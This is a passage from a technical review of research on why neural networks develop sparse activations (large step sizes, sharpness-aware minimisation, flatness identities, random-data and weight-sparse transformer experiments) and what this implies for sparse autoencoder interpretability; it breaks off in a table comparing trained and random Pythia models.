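Ordinary training does not usually add errors to the labels, but Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2023) argue in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* that large steps alone can produce a similar effect. They start from a common schedule that keeps the step size large for a while and then reduces it. During the large-step phase, the training loss often stops falling, which they call loss stabilisation, yet running this phase for longer gives a lower final test error.

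They explain it by the parameters bouncing from one side of a valley in the loss to the other. They prove that this happens in a model with one parameter, f(x) = θ²x, whose correct value is θ = 1. If all inputs equal 1, one step of size η gives

θ ← θ + ηθ(1 − θ²).

With η = 1.1, the parameter θ eventually alternates between about 0.81 and 1.12, and the loss, ¼(1 − θ²)², alternates between about 0.028 and 0.015. The theorem, which also allows the inputs to vary, shows that for a certain range of step sizes the loss stays between two positive bounds and θ eventually jumps across the solution at every step.

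The next part of the argument rewrites SGD as full gradient descent with noisy labels. When SGD picks example k out of n, it takes the same step that full gradient descent would take if the targets were yᵢ + ξᵢ, with

ξᵢ = (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)(1 − n·[i = k]),

where the bracket is 1 for the chosen example and 0 for the others. The errors ξᵢ average to zero, and their variance is proportional to the training loss. They normally fade as the network fits the data, but if the loss stabilises at some level δ, they persist. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore conjecture that SGD behaves during the plateau like gradient descent with constant label noise, which they model as

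dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(ηδ) φ(θ)ᵀ dB.

Here L is the training loss, φ is the matrix whose rows are the gradients ∇f(xᵢ), and B is Brownian motion (continuous random noise). The rewriting of SGD is exact, but the continuous model is an approximation, which they checked by simulation. In diagonal networks and small ReLU networks, the simulated equation behaved much like SGD. Without the noise term, they saw no comparable sparsity.

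For diagonal linear networks, Andriushchenko and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues for similar noisy dynamics. Under conditions that make sparse recovery possible, coefficients outside the support of the sparsest exact fit shrink to zero exponentially fast. The others stay within order √(ηδ) of their correct values, so reducing the step size later recovers the sparsest predictor. In an experiment with 80 examples, 200 input variables and 20 nonzero true coefficients, a longer large-step phase gave a sparser predictor. Full-batch gradient descent with large steps also reached a plateau but gave a much less sparse predictor, which suggests that large steps without sampling noise aren't enough.

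This establishes sparsity of coefficients, as do the theorems on small starting weights. For other networks, Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that the noise tends to reduce the L2 norms of the columns of φ. Each column belongs to one parameter and lists how strongly that parameter affects the prediction on each training input. In a two-layer ReLU network, the columns for wⱼ shrink if neuron j is active on fewer inputs, so Andriushchenko and colleagues infer a bias toward sparse activations.

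If the conjecture means that training minimises the sum of the squared column norms, that sum is R, which is 200 for all three networks in the table. If it means the sum of the norms, the result depends on the coordinates. For inputs along the coordinate axes and the best rescaling, the sum is about 63 for the single always-active neuron, 200 for the 100 neurons with one input each, and about 632 for the 100 identical neurons. Minimising this sum favours fewer neurons, even if they are always active. These calculations show that smaller columns need not mean rarer activations, but they do not refute the conjecture, which is about the path of training and not just its end point.

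### What the step-size experiments measured

Andriushchenko and colleagues measure sparsity in ReLU networks with a feature sparsity coefficient, which is the share of a layer's activations that are nonzero and distinct, averaged over the training set. Two neurons count as one if their activations have a correlation of at least 0.95. A coefficient of 100% means every neuron is active and distinct, and lower values mean more sparsity. "Feature" here means a neuron or a group of highly correlated neurons, not a direction in an SAE's dictionary.

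The coefficient can fall because each input activates fewer neurons, because some neurons have died, or because neurons have become copies of one another. If identical neurons count as one, the coefficient is 1% for all three networks in the table. The share of nonzero activations is 1% for two of them and 100% for the network of copies. Andriushchenko and colleagues merge neurons deliberately. In their two-layer experiments, large steps made the neurons cluster along a few directions, and they note that many neurons in a cluster are often active but implement the same feature.

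The coefficient fell during the large-step phase in every type of ReLU network tested. The largest were DenseNets, image classifiers in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier ones, trained on three standard image data sets. At the end of the network, the coefficient was typically 50–60% with small steps, close to the 50% expected at a random start, and 10–20% with larger steps. Training used no explicit regularisation.

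This large difference shows that the choice of step size affects the activations. But the coefficient merges copies, so it doesn't measure how much of the difference comes from rows with more zeros in the table of activations. Test error fell along with the coefficient, and Andriushchenko and colleagues leave open whether one causes the other on natural data.

A smaller experiment distinguishes activation sparsity from weight sparsity more clearly. They trained a ReLU network with 100 neurons on the 12-point regression problem of Blanc and colleagues and tracked the rank of φ, which measures how many independent ways the parameters can change the predictions. The rank fell during the large-step phase, which they report happened "because of zero activations, and not because of zero weights", so a theorem about weight sparsity would not have covered this effect.

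### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Some training methods, such as sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), seek flatness explicitly. SAM first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues, 2023) shows that for small ρ this amounts to adding ρ‖∇ℓ‖ to the loss ℓ on each example. For a squared loss, ‖∇ℓ‖ is proportional to the size of the error times ‖∇f‖, the quantity whose square appears in R.

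They prove that, in a two-layer ReLU network, each SAM step contains a part that lowers neuron j's pre-activation by

ηρ · (√ℓ / ‖∇f‖) · σ(wⱼ·x) · ‖x‖².

This amount is proportional to the activation σ(wⱼ·x). On its own, the term multiplies a positive pre-activation by a factor slightly below 1, which shrinks it but keeps it positive. Switching the neuron off requires something more, such as the rest of the gradient, steps on other inputs or a very large step. The added penalty also does not distinguish between the three networks in the table, since ‖∇f‖ equals √2 on every input in each.

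In an experiment with three teacher neurons and 100 student neurons, SAM nevertheless left only 10 of the student neurons active on any training example at the largest ρ. The weight norms rose with ρ, so SAM had silenced the other 90 without shrinking their weights to zero. The experiment does not show whether the 10 active neurons fire rarely.

### An equality between flatness and activity

A group at Nanjing University has tried to explain activation sparsity in deep networks under ordinary training. (The lead author, Ze Peng, is not the Peng of the work on atomic features.) They study the multilayer perceptron (MLP) block of a transformer, a hidden layer of neurons between two weight matrices. In networks with ReLU, many of these neurons output zero on any given input. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* offers one existing explanation, but it covers only the first training step.

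Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*, argue for activation sparsity by ruling out the alternatives. They take from earlier work that SGD tends to find flat minima, and reason that at a flat minimum the loss should also be robust to small changes in the hidden activations. A network can achieve this robustness by having many neurons with zero slope on a given input, which for ReLU means that they output zero. It could also shrink a certain weight matrix or have gradients that avoid the directions the matrix amplifies.

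To rule out that the matrix shrinks, Peng and colleagues cite the observed tendency of weights to grow during training. To rule out that training avoids the amplified directions, they use measurements on two transformers, in which most nonzero eigenvalues of the relevant matrix differed by a factor of at most 100 for most of training. They prove that the eigenvalues are concentrated in this way at initialisation and discuss theoretically why this should continue. The argument covers plain networks with normalised layer inputs, and extends to transformers if training adds noise to the weights. Its central theorem shows that sparsity can be a source of robustness, but the claim that sparsity must be the source also depends on these observations about trained networks.

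Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, replace this chain of bounds with an equality. For a ReLU layer that processes one vector x per example, let gⱼ be the derivative of the loss with respect to neuron j's activation. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights into that neuron is gⱼx if the neuron is active and zero otherwise, so its squared length is gⱼ²‖x‖² or zero. Adding these up over the neurons and averaging over the training set gives

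average number of active neurons = F / (mean of gⱼ²‖x‖² over active pairs),

where F is the average squared gradient with respect to the layer's incoming weights, and an active pair is a neuron together with an input on which it fires. The formula merely says that a total equals a count times a mean.

A second identity connects F to flatness. For the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, F equals the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to those weights plus a similar term for the probability itself. Peng and colleagues call F augmented flatness, and a lower F means a flatter loss. Transformers apply the same weights to many tokens (pieces of text or image), so for them Peng and colleagues derive the same equality by treating each token as having its own copy of the weights. F then describes the network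 with copied weights rather than the original.

Both identities hold for any weights at which the derivatives exist, including random ones, so they do not show that training makes activations sparse or that a flatter network is sparser. For example, suppose each network in the table makes the same small error r on every input. With the squared loss, F is r² for all three, so they are equally flat. The mean in the denominator is also r² for the first two, which gives one active neuron per input. For the network with 100 identical neurons, the mean is r²/100, which gives 100 active neurons per input.

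Peng and colleagues measured both parts of the ratio while training an image transformer with ReLU on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. F rose, so by this measure the blocks became less flat, but the denominator rose faster and the ratio fell. As a hypothetical example, if F rose from 6 to 12 and the denominator rose from 0.2 to 1.2, the number of active neurons would fall from 30 to 10. Later in the ImageNet run, activity increased again, which they tentatively attribute to slower growth of the denominator.

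These measurements do not support the simple explanation that networks become sparse because they become flat. Peng and colleagues say they cannot explain theoretically why the two quantities change as they do. They suggest that training has already optimised the other factors that affect flatness and can now improve only sparsity, but they call this "only a sketchy conjecture".

The equality was more successful as a guide to designing models. The researchers modified transformers to raise the denominator, strengthen the gradient noise and change the activation function. On the ImageNet test set, these changes lowered the share of nonzero activations from 8.7% to 5.5%, while accuracy fell from 77.35% to 76.77%. In the language model T5, the share fell from 29.9% to 18.0%. Because of the cost, the researchers trained each model only once.

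Both papers restrict their theory to training samples, but this seems to matter little in practice for the unmodified networks. In the ImageNet transformer, 10.4% of activations were nonzero on the training data, averaged over the whole run, compared with 8.7% on the test data at the end. The modified networks, however, were sparser on the training data than on the test data, which Peng and colleagues describe as overfitting of sparsity.

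### Zero slope or zero output

Under ReLU, a neuron has zero output exactly when it has zero slope. Flatness arguments are about slopes, because a neuron with zero slope passes no gradient to its incoming weights. Peng and colleagues tested whether training drives neurons toward zero output or zero slope by designing activation functions that are constant but nonzero over part of their range of inputs.

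They trained image transformers with four such functions and added one of their own modifications to strengthen the effect. In most blocks, at least 70% of the slopes in the deeper layers became zero. The functions have nonzero outputs where their slope is zero, so the activations were dense. Moving the flat stretch did not change the general pattern.

In these experiments, training made neurons insensitive to their inputs, whether or not it also made them silent. An SAE trained on such a layer would first have to subtract the constant output, which the constant term in its decoder could do. A layer with dense activations could therefore still have a sparse code, and counting its zeros would not show whether it did.

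### From ReLU neurons to dictionary features

In all the arguments above, activation sparsity means that few neurons are active. The penalty R sums squared derivatives over the network's parameters, and the equality of Peng and colleagues sums them over the weights into each neuron. A feature in an overcomplete dictionary (one with more directions than the layer has neurons) has no parameter of its own in the network, so neither formula has a term for whether the feature is active.

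A count of active neurons could still limit the number of active features under special conditions. Suppose each feature raises the pre-activations of five specific neurons, no feature lowers any, and the biases are zero. If a neuron is inactive, every feature that raises its pre-activation must then be inactive too. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, if each feature's five neurons are chosen at random, 20 active features would activate about 95 neurons, and few of the other features would have all five of their neurons among those 95.

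Superposition violates the condition that features never lower a pre-activation. A neuron that computes ReLU(z₁ − z₂) outputs zero when both features are absent and also when both are present at equal strength, so a zero output does not show that either feature is inactive. The toy model of superposition uses opposite directions of this kind, so the argument fails in the setting that SAEs are meant to handle.

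Smooth activation functions cause a separate problem. GELU, a common alternative to ReLU in transformers, approaches zero for very negative inputs without reaching it. Its output and its slope are each exactly zero at only one finite input, so a count of nonzero values almost always equals the full width of the layer. The equality between activity and flatness then gives no information about sparsity. One could instead count outputs above a threshold, but the theorems would not apply to that count.

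The experiments with SAM suggest that whether training makes activations sparse depends on more than how active neurons are counted. When Andriushchenko and colleagues trained an image transformer with GELU, a larger ρ did not reduce the number of active neurons, and they found no sparsity along the coordinate axes of the residual stream. SAM did reduce the rank of the activations, measured as the number of principal components needed to cover 99% of their variance, and most of the reduction came from the attention layers.

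Lower rank means that the activations of all inputs together occupy fewer dimensions, which is not sparsity in a dictionary either. The rank would fall if training removed features altogether, even if every remaining feature were active on every input.

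## Experiments that change the data, the noise or the weights

The flatness arguments do not show how much of the sparsity in trained networks comes from the training data. Andriushchenko and colleagues varied the step size and kept the data fixed. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues at Google first established how sparse ordinary ReLU transformers are, then replaced the training data.

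The main language model was T5-Base, which learns to fill in missing stretches of web text and has 24 MLP blocks with 3,072 neurons each. Before training, about 50% of the activations were nonzero, as expected from random weights. After training, the average was 2.7%, or about 83 neurons per block for each token, and individual blocks ranged from 1.1% to 12.0%. The training objective did not penalise activity. The percentages were nearly the same on text the model had not been trained on.

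To check whether the low percentage meant that most neurons had died, Li and colleagues ran about 410,000 tokens through a trained T5 and recorded how often each neuron in the first block fired. Every neuron fired at least once. About 93.5% of the neurons fired on less than 10% of the tokens, 99% fired on more than 1%, and a few fired on about half. The other blocks looked similar. In the table of activations, the rows had become emptier but no column was empty, so the low percentage reflects neuron activation sparsity rather than dead neurons.

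Larger models had a lower percentage of active neurons. In a T5 with 32 layers, the figure was below 1% in many of the middle layers. Widening the MLP blocks also lowered the percentage, but it raised the number of active neurons. For example, 3% of 3,000 neurons is 90, while 1% of 12,000 is 120. Wider networks are therefore sparser by percentage but not by count.

### Training on random data

The sparsity might come from the structure of natural images and text, or from the labels. Li and colleagues tested both explanations with an image transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million labelled photographs. They replaced the model's usual GELU with ReLU so that they could count zeros, and this lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. With the ordinary data, 6.3% of the model's activations were nonzero.

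One experiment replaced some or all of the labels with random ones. Another used a fixed set of images but made every pixel an independent random number. A network can fit either data set only by memorising it. A third experiment generated new random images with random labels throughout training, so the network never saw the same pair twice and had nothing to memorise.

| Training data | What there is to learn | Nonzero activations |
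|---|---|---|
| Photographs with random labels | Which label goes with which photograph | Under 10% in every layer |
| Random images, fixed set | Which label goes with which image | Under 10% in every layer |
| Unlimited random images and labels | Nothing about individual images | About 10% to 20% in the middle layers, fewer in the first four |

Activity fell as the share of random labels rose to 70%. With all labels random, the earlier layers became sparser and the later ones denser. Compared with natural images, the fixed random images also made the first layers sparser and the last few denser. But every layer in every run ended far below the 50% activity of an untrained network.

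Neuron activations can therefore become sparse without natural data. The most intuitive reason to believe the SAE premise is that any one text or image contains few of the things it could contain. This is not true of an image made of independent random pixels, but the activations became sparse anyway. So sparse neuron activations are weak evidence that a network has found sparse structure in its data.

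The experiments do not show what the active neurons represent. A network that memorises a fixed set of random images could, in principle, learn a separate feature for each image. Each feature would then be active on only one training input, so the two runs with fixed data are compatible with sparse features as well as sparse neurons.

The run with unlimited data is harder to reconcile with that reading. Its labels are independent of its images, so the best prediction is the same for every image. A neuron that fires on some images but not others can only add error, unless later weights cancel its effect. Silencing neurons is therefore one way to lower the loss in this run, and explaining it doesn't require an implicit bias. But shrinking the neurons' outgoing weights would work just as well, and an implicit bias could still influence which of the two happens.

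Li and colleagues mention one result about directions other than the neuron axes. In a trained classifier, a phenomenon called neural collapse makes the last layer's activations approximately 1-sparse after a suitable rotation, so one entry stands out for each image. This is closer to feature activation sparsity than sparsity measured across neurons is. But each image in a classification data set has one correct label, so having one active entry per image reproduces the sparsity of the labels.

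### What happens at the first step

Having found that neither labels, natural data nor memorisation fully explains the sparsity, Li and colleagues suggest that it may come from the dynamics of training. They support this with a theorem about the gradient at initialisation. Suppose the network's output is

f = Vσ(p),

where p holds the pre-activations of the last hidden layer, σ is ReLU, and column vᵢ of V holds the weights out of neuron i. For the squared loss ½‖f − y‖², the derivative with respect to the pre-activation of an active neuron is

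∂ℓ/∂pᵢ = pᵢ‖vᵢ‖² + Σ_{j≠i} σ(pⱼ)⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ − ⟨vᵢ, y⟩.

At initialisation, V is random with mean zero and uncorrelated columns, and it is independent of the target y. The second and third terms therefore average to zero. The first term is positive, so the derivative is positive on average, and gradient descent lowers pᵢ. The theorem gives the same sign for the cross-entropy loss.

This is because an untrained neuron pushes the output in a random direction, which is usually worse than adding nothing. For example, a network might have one output with a target of 3 and one hidden neuron with an activation of 2. The neuron's output weight is equally likely to be +1 or −1.

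| Output weight | Output | Derivative with respect to p |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2 | −1 |
| −1 | −2 | 5 |

Training raises the activation when the weight is +1, because the output is too low, and lowers it when the weight is −1, where the derivative is five times as large. The average derivative is 2. An inactive neuron has a derivative of zero, so training on that input does not raise its activation.

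The theorem no longer applies after the first training step, because the update makes V correlated with y. In the example, one gradient step of size 0.1 on the output weight changes +1 to 1.2 and −1 to 0. The derivatives for the same activation become −0.72 and 0. Their average, −0.36, has the opposite sign from the average before the step, so training would now raise the activation.

In larger networks, many more terms contribute, and the reversal may come later. In T5, the share of nonzero activations kept falling for some time, then settled at a low level. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not cover this later period, when most learning happens.

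Another gap is between activations and weights. The theorem gives the derivative with respect to one pre-activation on one input, but training can change that pre-activation only through weights that all inputs share. An update that lowers a neuron's pre-activation on one image may therefore raise it on another. As with SAM, an activation can also shrink without reaching zero.

The theorem makes no assumption about the structure of the inputs, which fits the experiments with random data. For the same reason, it cannot explain sparse features. It would apply equally to a layer whose neurons each respond to a meaningful property and to one whose neurons respond to no meaningful property.

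### Noise in the inputs

The random labels in these experiments were noise that stayed fixed throughout training, whereas Blanc and colleagues studied label errors that changed during training. A simple calculation shows that noise in the inputs could act on activations more directly.

Suppose a ReLU neuron has nothing useful to contribute on some input, and its pre-activation is 0 before noise and bias are added. Gaussian noise in the input gives the pre-activation a standard deviation of s. With no bias, the neuron's mean squared output is s²/2. With a bias of −2s, the neuron is active only 2.3% of the time and its mean squared output falls to about 0.006s², which is 87 times less. If this output only disturbs the prediction, training on noisy inputs favours the negative bias. A neuron with a strong signal on other inputs could keep most of that signal, and later weights could compensate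 for what the bias removes.

Negative biases would lower the loss on noisy data by removing noise, which would lead to sparse neuron activations. The calculation assumes that the neuron contributes nothing on most inputs. If every neuron were useful on every input, the negative biases would remove signal along with noise.

Li and colleagues tested the opposite direction, whether sparsity affects how a model handles noise. They trained image transformers with all but the 128 largest activations in each MLP block set to zero, and compared them with ordinary ones on ImageNet-1k.

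| Test | Ordinary transformer | 128 largest activations |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 74.85% | 74.83% |
| Gaussian noise added to test images | 39.54% | 42.29% |
| 40% of training labels random | 59.44% | 62.13% |
| 80% of training labels random | 25.35% | 30.80% |

Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, while accuracy under noise rose by 2 to 6 points. This is consistent with the calculation, because the cap silences weakly active neurons. But the cap imposed the sparsity, so the benefit does not show that noisy training would have produced sparsity.

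### Transformers trained with sparse weights

Other experiments force most weights to be zero and test whether activations or features become sparser too. The most extensive are by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained small transformers on Python code. A typical model had eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels.

The models were trained with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent. After every step, all but the largest-magnitude entries in each weight matrix were set to zero. The number of nonzero weights allowed fell gradually from all of them to the final target over the first half of training. Zeroed weights still received gradients, so a connection could return if its next update made it large enough. Each neuron kept at least four nonzero weights, to reduce the number of dead neurons.

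To test whether the resulting models were easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform it. An optimiser learned which nodes to keep, and the researchers replaced every other node's activation with its average over the training data.

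At a comparable loss on the training data, the circuits in the weight-sparse models had roughly 16 times fewer edges than those in dense models. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in it detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single marks. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. Deleting the nodes of such circuits from the full models severely damaged performance on the tasks, which is evidence that the models rely on them.

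Other circuits were more complicated. In one that counts nested brackets, the main parts have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without already knowing the task. Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

The models generally also had the separate cap on activations, which left 1 in 4 nonzero at each point where a layer reads, writes or computes them. Gao and colleagues found that some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between ability and circuit size, but too much made it worse.

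They also report that the kurtosis of the residual stream rises as the weights become sparser, and call this some evidence that activation sparsity "emerges naturally from weight sparsity". This is the closest any measurement in these studies comes to directly testing whether one kind of sparsity leads to the other.

But kurtosis can also rise simply because fewer neurons contribute to each channel of the residual stream. A channel adds up contributions from many neurons, and a sum of many independent terms is close to Gaussian however sparse the terms are. If n terms are independent and similar, the excess kurtosis of their sum (the amount by which its kurtosis exceeds a Gaussian's) is 1/n of that of a single term. For terms with an excess kurtosis of 12, a sum of 100 has 0.12 and a sum of four has 3. Removing connections would therefore make the channels look sparser even if every neuron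 fired as often as before.

In that case, the weights would have changed how features line up with the channels, not how many features are active. This possibility fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a model with sparser weights could have more nodes active at once before they began to mix unrelated concepts. Weight sparsity seems to have partly substituted for activation sparsity in keeping concepts separate, rather than causing it.

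If activations were capped in these runs, as in most of their models, the rise in kurtosis reflects both constraints. Their training method also leaves many dead neurons, which would add zeros to the activation count for every input.

A weight-sparse model can also serve as a dictionary for a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. They note that each bridge can be seen as an SAE whose features are the sparse model's residual channels. The translated activations are sparse because the bridge's encoder keeps only its largest outputs, as in a TopK SAE. By changing one of the sparse model's channels, which recorded the type of quotation mark, they raised the dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quote.

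### Explaining single weights

Each circuit above belongs to one task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single weight has a describable role across all the text a model was trained on. They set one weight to zero, recorded the tokens at which the model's predictions changed most, and gave the passages containing those tokens to a language model, which wrote short Python functions meant to predict from nearby tokens where the weight matters.

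With a good function, restoring the weight only where the function returns "true" repairs most of the damage, and restoring it only where the function returns "false" repairs little. Suppose the loss is 2.000 with the weight and 2.010 without it. If restoring the weight at the "true" positions lowers the loss to 2.001, that repairs 90% of the damage. If restoring it at the "false" positions lowers the loss to 2.008, that repairs 20%. The score is the lower of 90% and 100% − 20%, so it is 80%, which passes the 75% threshold. A function that returns "true" at more than half of all positions fails automatically, because otherwise a function that always returned "true" would get a perfect score.

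Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then tested each function on ten further samples of text and counted a weight only if its average score reliably passed.

| Model | Training text | Nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse model of Gao and colleagues | Python code | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse model by Jacob Drori | Simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model by Drori, same architecture | Simple stories | 1.5% |
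| Pythia-70m, dense | Mixed text | 0.4% |

The abstract gives a higher range for the sparse models, 12% to 31%, but even their strict rates are far above the dense models' rates. The best comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training text. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the four models stayed in the same order.

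Some of the gap may arise because individual weights have smaller effects in dense models. Removing one weight from a dense model rarely changed the loss noticeably, and small effects are hard to tell from chance. In a model with 50 times fewer nonzero weights, each weight has to account for more of the computation, so a test that removes weights one at a time is better suited to sparse models.

One neuron in the model of Gao and colleagues fires on numbers and has nine nonzero incoming weights. Different weights matter for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. The weights themselves are the same on every input, so the experiment's result depends on both the weights and the activations. The experiment doesn't count how many features are active on one input, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that knowing when a weight matters is not the same as knowing what it computes.

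### Pruning after training

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether weight sparsity itself makes networks easier to understand, using DeiT-III, an image transformer trained in the usual way on ImageNet. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the model's weights, then trained it briefly to recover its accuracy. One method removed the weights with the smallest magnitude. Another, Wanda, removed those with the smallest product of magnitude and input size.

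The extra training changes a model even without pruning, so Zhang also applied it to an unpruned copy. The original model had an accuracy of 83.7%, the unpruned copy 81.6%, and the Wanda models 80.4% and 61.5% at the two levels of pruning.

For each of 100 classes, such as the American alligator, Zhang looked for a circuit, a small set of nodes that reproduces the model's decision about whether an image belongs to that class. Smaller circuits often reproduce a model less accurately, so Zhang compared circuits that matched their models equally well. In the original model, the circuits contained 15.0% of the nodes on average, or about 11,000. In the four Wanda models in the main comparison, that share was between 0.57 and 0.84 percentage points higher. In a separate comparison, the extra training alone added 0.24 points, and Wanda pruning at 70% added another 0.58.

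The same circuits had only a third or a ninth as many weights as before. But this was only because the whole model had fewer weights, and the circuits contained at least as large a share of the remaining weights as they had of the original ones. Edge counts in other studies raise a similar question. If 100 neurons each take input from the same 100 channels, a dense model has 10,000 edges between them. A model that keeps 1% of these has 100 edges but the same number of nodes. The 16-fold reduction in edges that Gao and colleagues found therefore does not by itself show that fewer nodes take part. The circuits they traced by hand are better evidence of simplicity.

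The method of finding circuits also affects the comparison. Transformers repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard size, so when a researcher removes nodes, the rescaling amplifies those that remain, and a few nodes can have the effect of many. Zhang, who credits Drori with pointing out this problem, prevented most of the amplification. Without that correction, the circuits of the original model lost much more accuracy than those of the 90% pruned models, which made the pruned circuits look smaller than they were. The models of Gao and colleagues rescale activations in a similar way, but Zhang did not test whether this affects Gao and colleagues' results.

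To check that the circuits reflect something real, Zhang pruned 70% of the weights without recovery training and then restored some of them. When the pruning method was Wanda, restoring only the weights inside a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage to predictions for that class. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%.

Zhang also trained SAEs on the last layer and measured how well their features distinguish images of one class from others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.687 for the original model, 0.673 for the unpruned copy and 0.661 for the Wanda model at 70%. By this measure, pruning did not make the features more specific. The comparison provides little evidence about feature activation sparsity, because the type of SAE Zhang used sets the average number of active features in advance.

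| | Gao and colleagues | Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim | Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| When weights become zero | During training | During training | After training |
| Nonzero weights | About 0.1% in the sparsest model | About 1% to 2% | 30% or 10% |
| Unit of comparison | Edges in a task's circuit | Single weights | Nodes in a class's circuit |
| Sparse model compared with dense | About 16 times fewer | More with a short explanation | Slightly more |

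The results are compatible. A network trained under a limit on its connections can learn a computation that suits the limit. Zhang suggests that pruning instead removes weights from a computation the network has already learned without that limit. This is a hypothesis, since the studies also differ in how many weights they removed, the kind of data they used and what they counted. Training DeiT-III with sparse weights from the start would test it.

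### Varying weight sparsity alone

None of these experiments varies weight sparsity alone and measures feature activation sparsity. Gao and colleagues usually constrained the activations as well, and Zhang's SAEs fixed the number of active features. The random-data experiments changed neither weight sparsity nor the training method, and they counted neurons rather than features.

To test whether sparse weights lead to sparse features, a researcher could train the same transformer on the same text at several levels of weight sparsity, with no cap on activations. For each model, they would train SAEs of one size with different numbers of active features K, and find the smallest K that reconstructs the activations to a fixed accuracy. If the hypothesis is right, this K should fall as the weights become sparser. Repeating the measurement on untrained models with equally sparse weights would show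 how much of the fall comes from training.

Even then, the required K could fall because the model has become worse. Suppose a dense model has 40 active features on a typical token, and a weight-sparse model of the same size fails to learn half of them. The required K would drop from 40 to 20, but the remaining 20 would be active as often as before. Widening the sparse model until its loss matches the dense model's would rule out this explanation, but the models would then also differ in width. An effect would be more convincing if it appeared both at equal size and at equal loss.

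The experiment would also need to report sparsity by both column and row. A dense model might represent "number" as one feature active on 6% of tokens, while a sparse model might have separate features for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, each active on 2%. Each of the sparse model's features is rarer, but a token still activates at most one of them.

Setting weights to zero by hand would still leave out the implicit bias that the theorems describe. An experiment could include it by training networks with the hyperbolic rule of Jacobs and Montúfar, then training SAEs on them to see whether the required K falls along with the number of weights.

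## What sparse autoencoders find in trained and random networks

A latent is one entry in an SAE's code, whether or not it corresponds to a feature the network represents. The number of active latents is weak evidence about the network, because the researcher sets it directly in a TopK SAE and controls it through the penalty's weight in an SAE with an L1 penalty. When Cunningham and colleagues varied this weight, accuracy fell smoothly as the codes became sparser. No particular number of active latents stood out, which they regarded as some evidence that activations have no single correct sparse decomposition.

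An SAE's reconstruction accuracy at a given L0 is more informative than L0 alone. Suppose a layer has 512 dimensions, and the dictionary contains each coordinate axis in both directions. If every activation vector has exactly 32 nonzero entries, a code with k = 32 reconstructs it perfectly. If the entries are instead independent Gaussians, keeping the 32 largest in magnitude also gives an L0 of 32 but explains only about a third of the variance.

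Researchers can also feed the reconstruction back into the network and measure how much worse its predictions become. Either measurement still needs an untrained network as a baseline.

### When L0 is wrong

An SAE can reach a low reconstruction error at a low L0 by learning the wrong features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 features active on average. An SAE they trained with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true features as its dictionary and the same L0 had an error of 4.88.

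The trained SAE does better because it mixes features that tend to occur together. Suppose feature A is present in 80% of the cases where feature B is present, both have strength 1, and their directions a and b are orthogonal. If the SAE can use only one latent on these inputs, a latent with direction b misses A 80% of the time, for an average squared error of 0.8. A latent with direction b + 0.8a has a squared error of 0.04 when A is present and 0.64 when it is absent, for an average of 0.16.

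Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the reconstruction error. In a smaller experiment with a true L0 of 2, they started an SAE at the correct solution but allowed it an average of only 1.8 active latents, and training moved it away from that solution. Setting L0 too high also mixed features, though many latents remained correct.

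One way to find the right L0 in real models is to look for the value at which the dictionary's directions overlap least, since mixing features makes latents resemble one another. In toy data, this value matched the true L0. In Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the overlap began to rise steeply when L0 fell below about 200, and SAEs near that value were also best at detecting known concepts from a few latents. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

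An L0 of 200 is 0.6% of the 32,768 latents in these dictionaries and about 9% of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, so it would satisfy the SAE premise. But the estimate assumes that a sparse decomposition exists, and the curve for one Gemma layer was nearly flat over a wide range of L0. The estimate also lacks an untrained network for comparison.

On the toy data, JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent learns its own threshold, reached an L0 close to the true value of 11 across a wide range of penalty weights. A similar plateau in a real network would suggest that the activations have a natural L0, so looking for one could be a better test. Cunningham and colleagues saw no such plateau in their curves, but they used a plain L1 penalty, which might not reveal one.

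### The same method on trained and random transformers

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) supplied the missing baseline. The study used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, whose developers also released the weights from before and during training. It compared five versions of each model.

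| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | Original random values | Original random values |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | New random values | New random values |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Trained | New random values |
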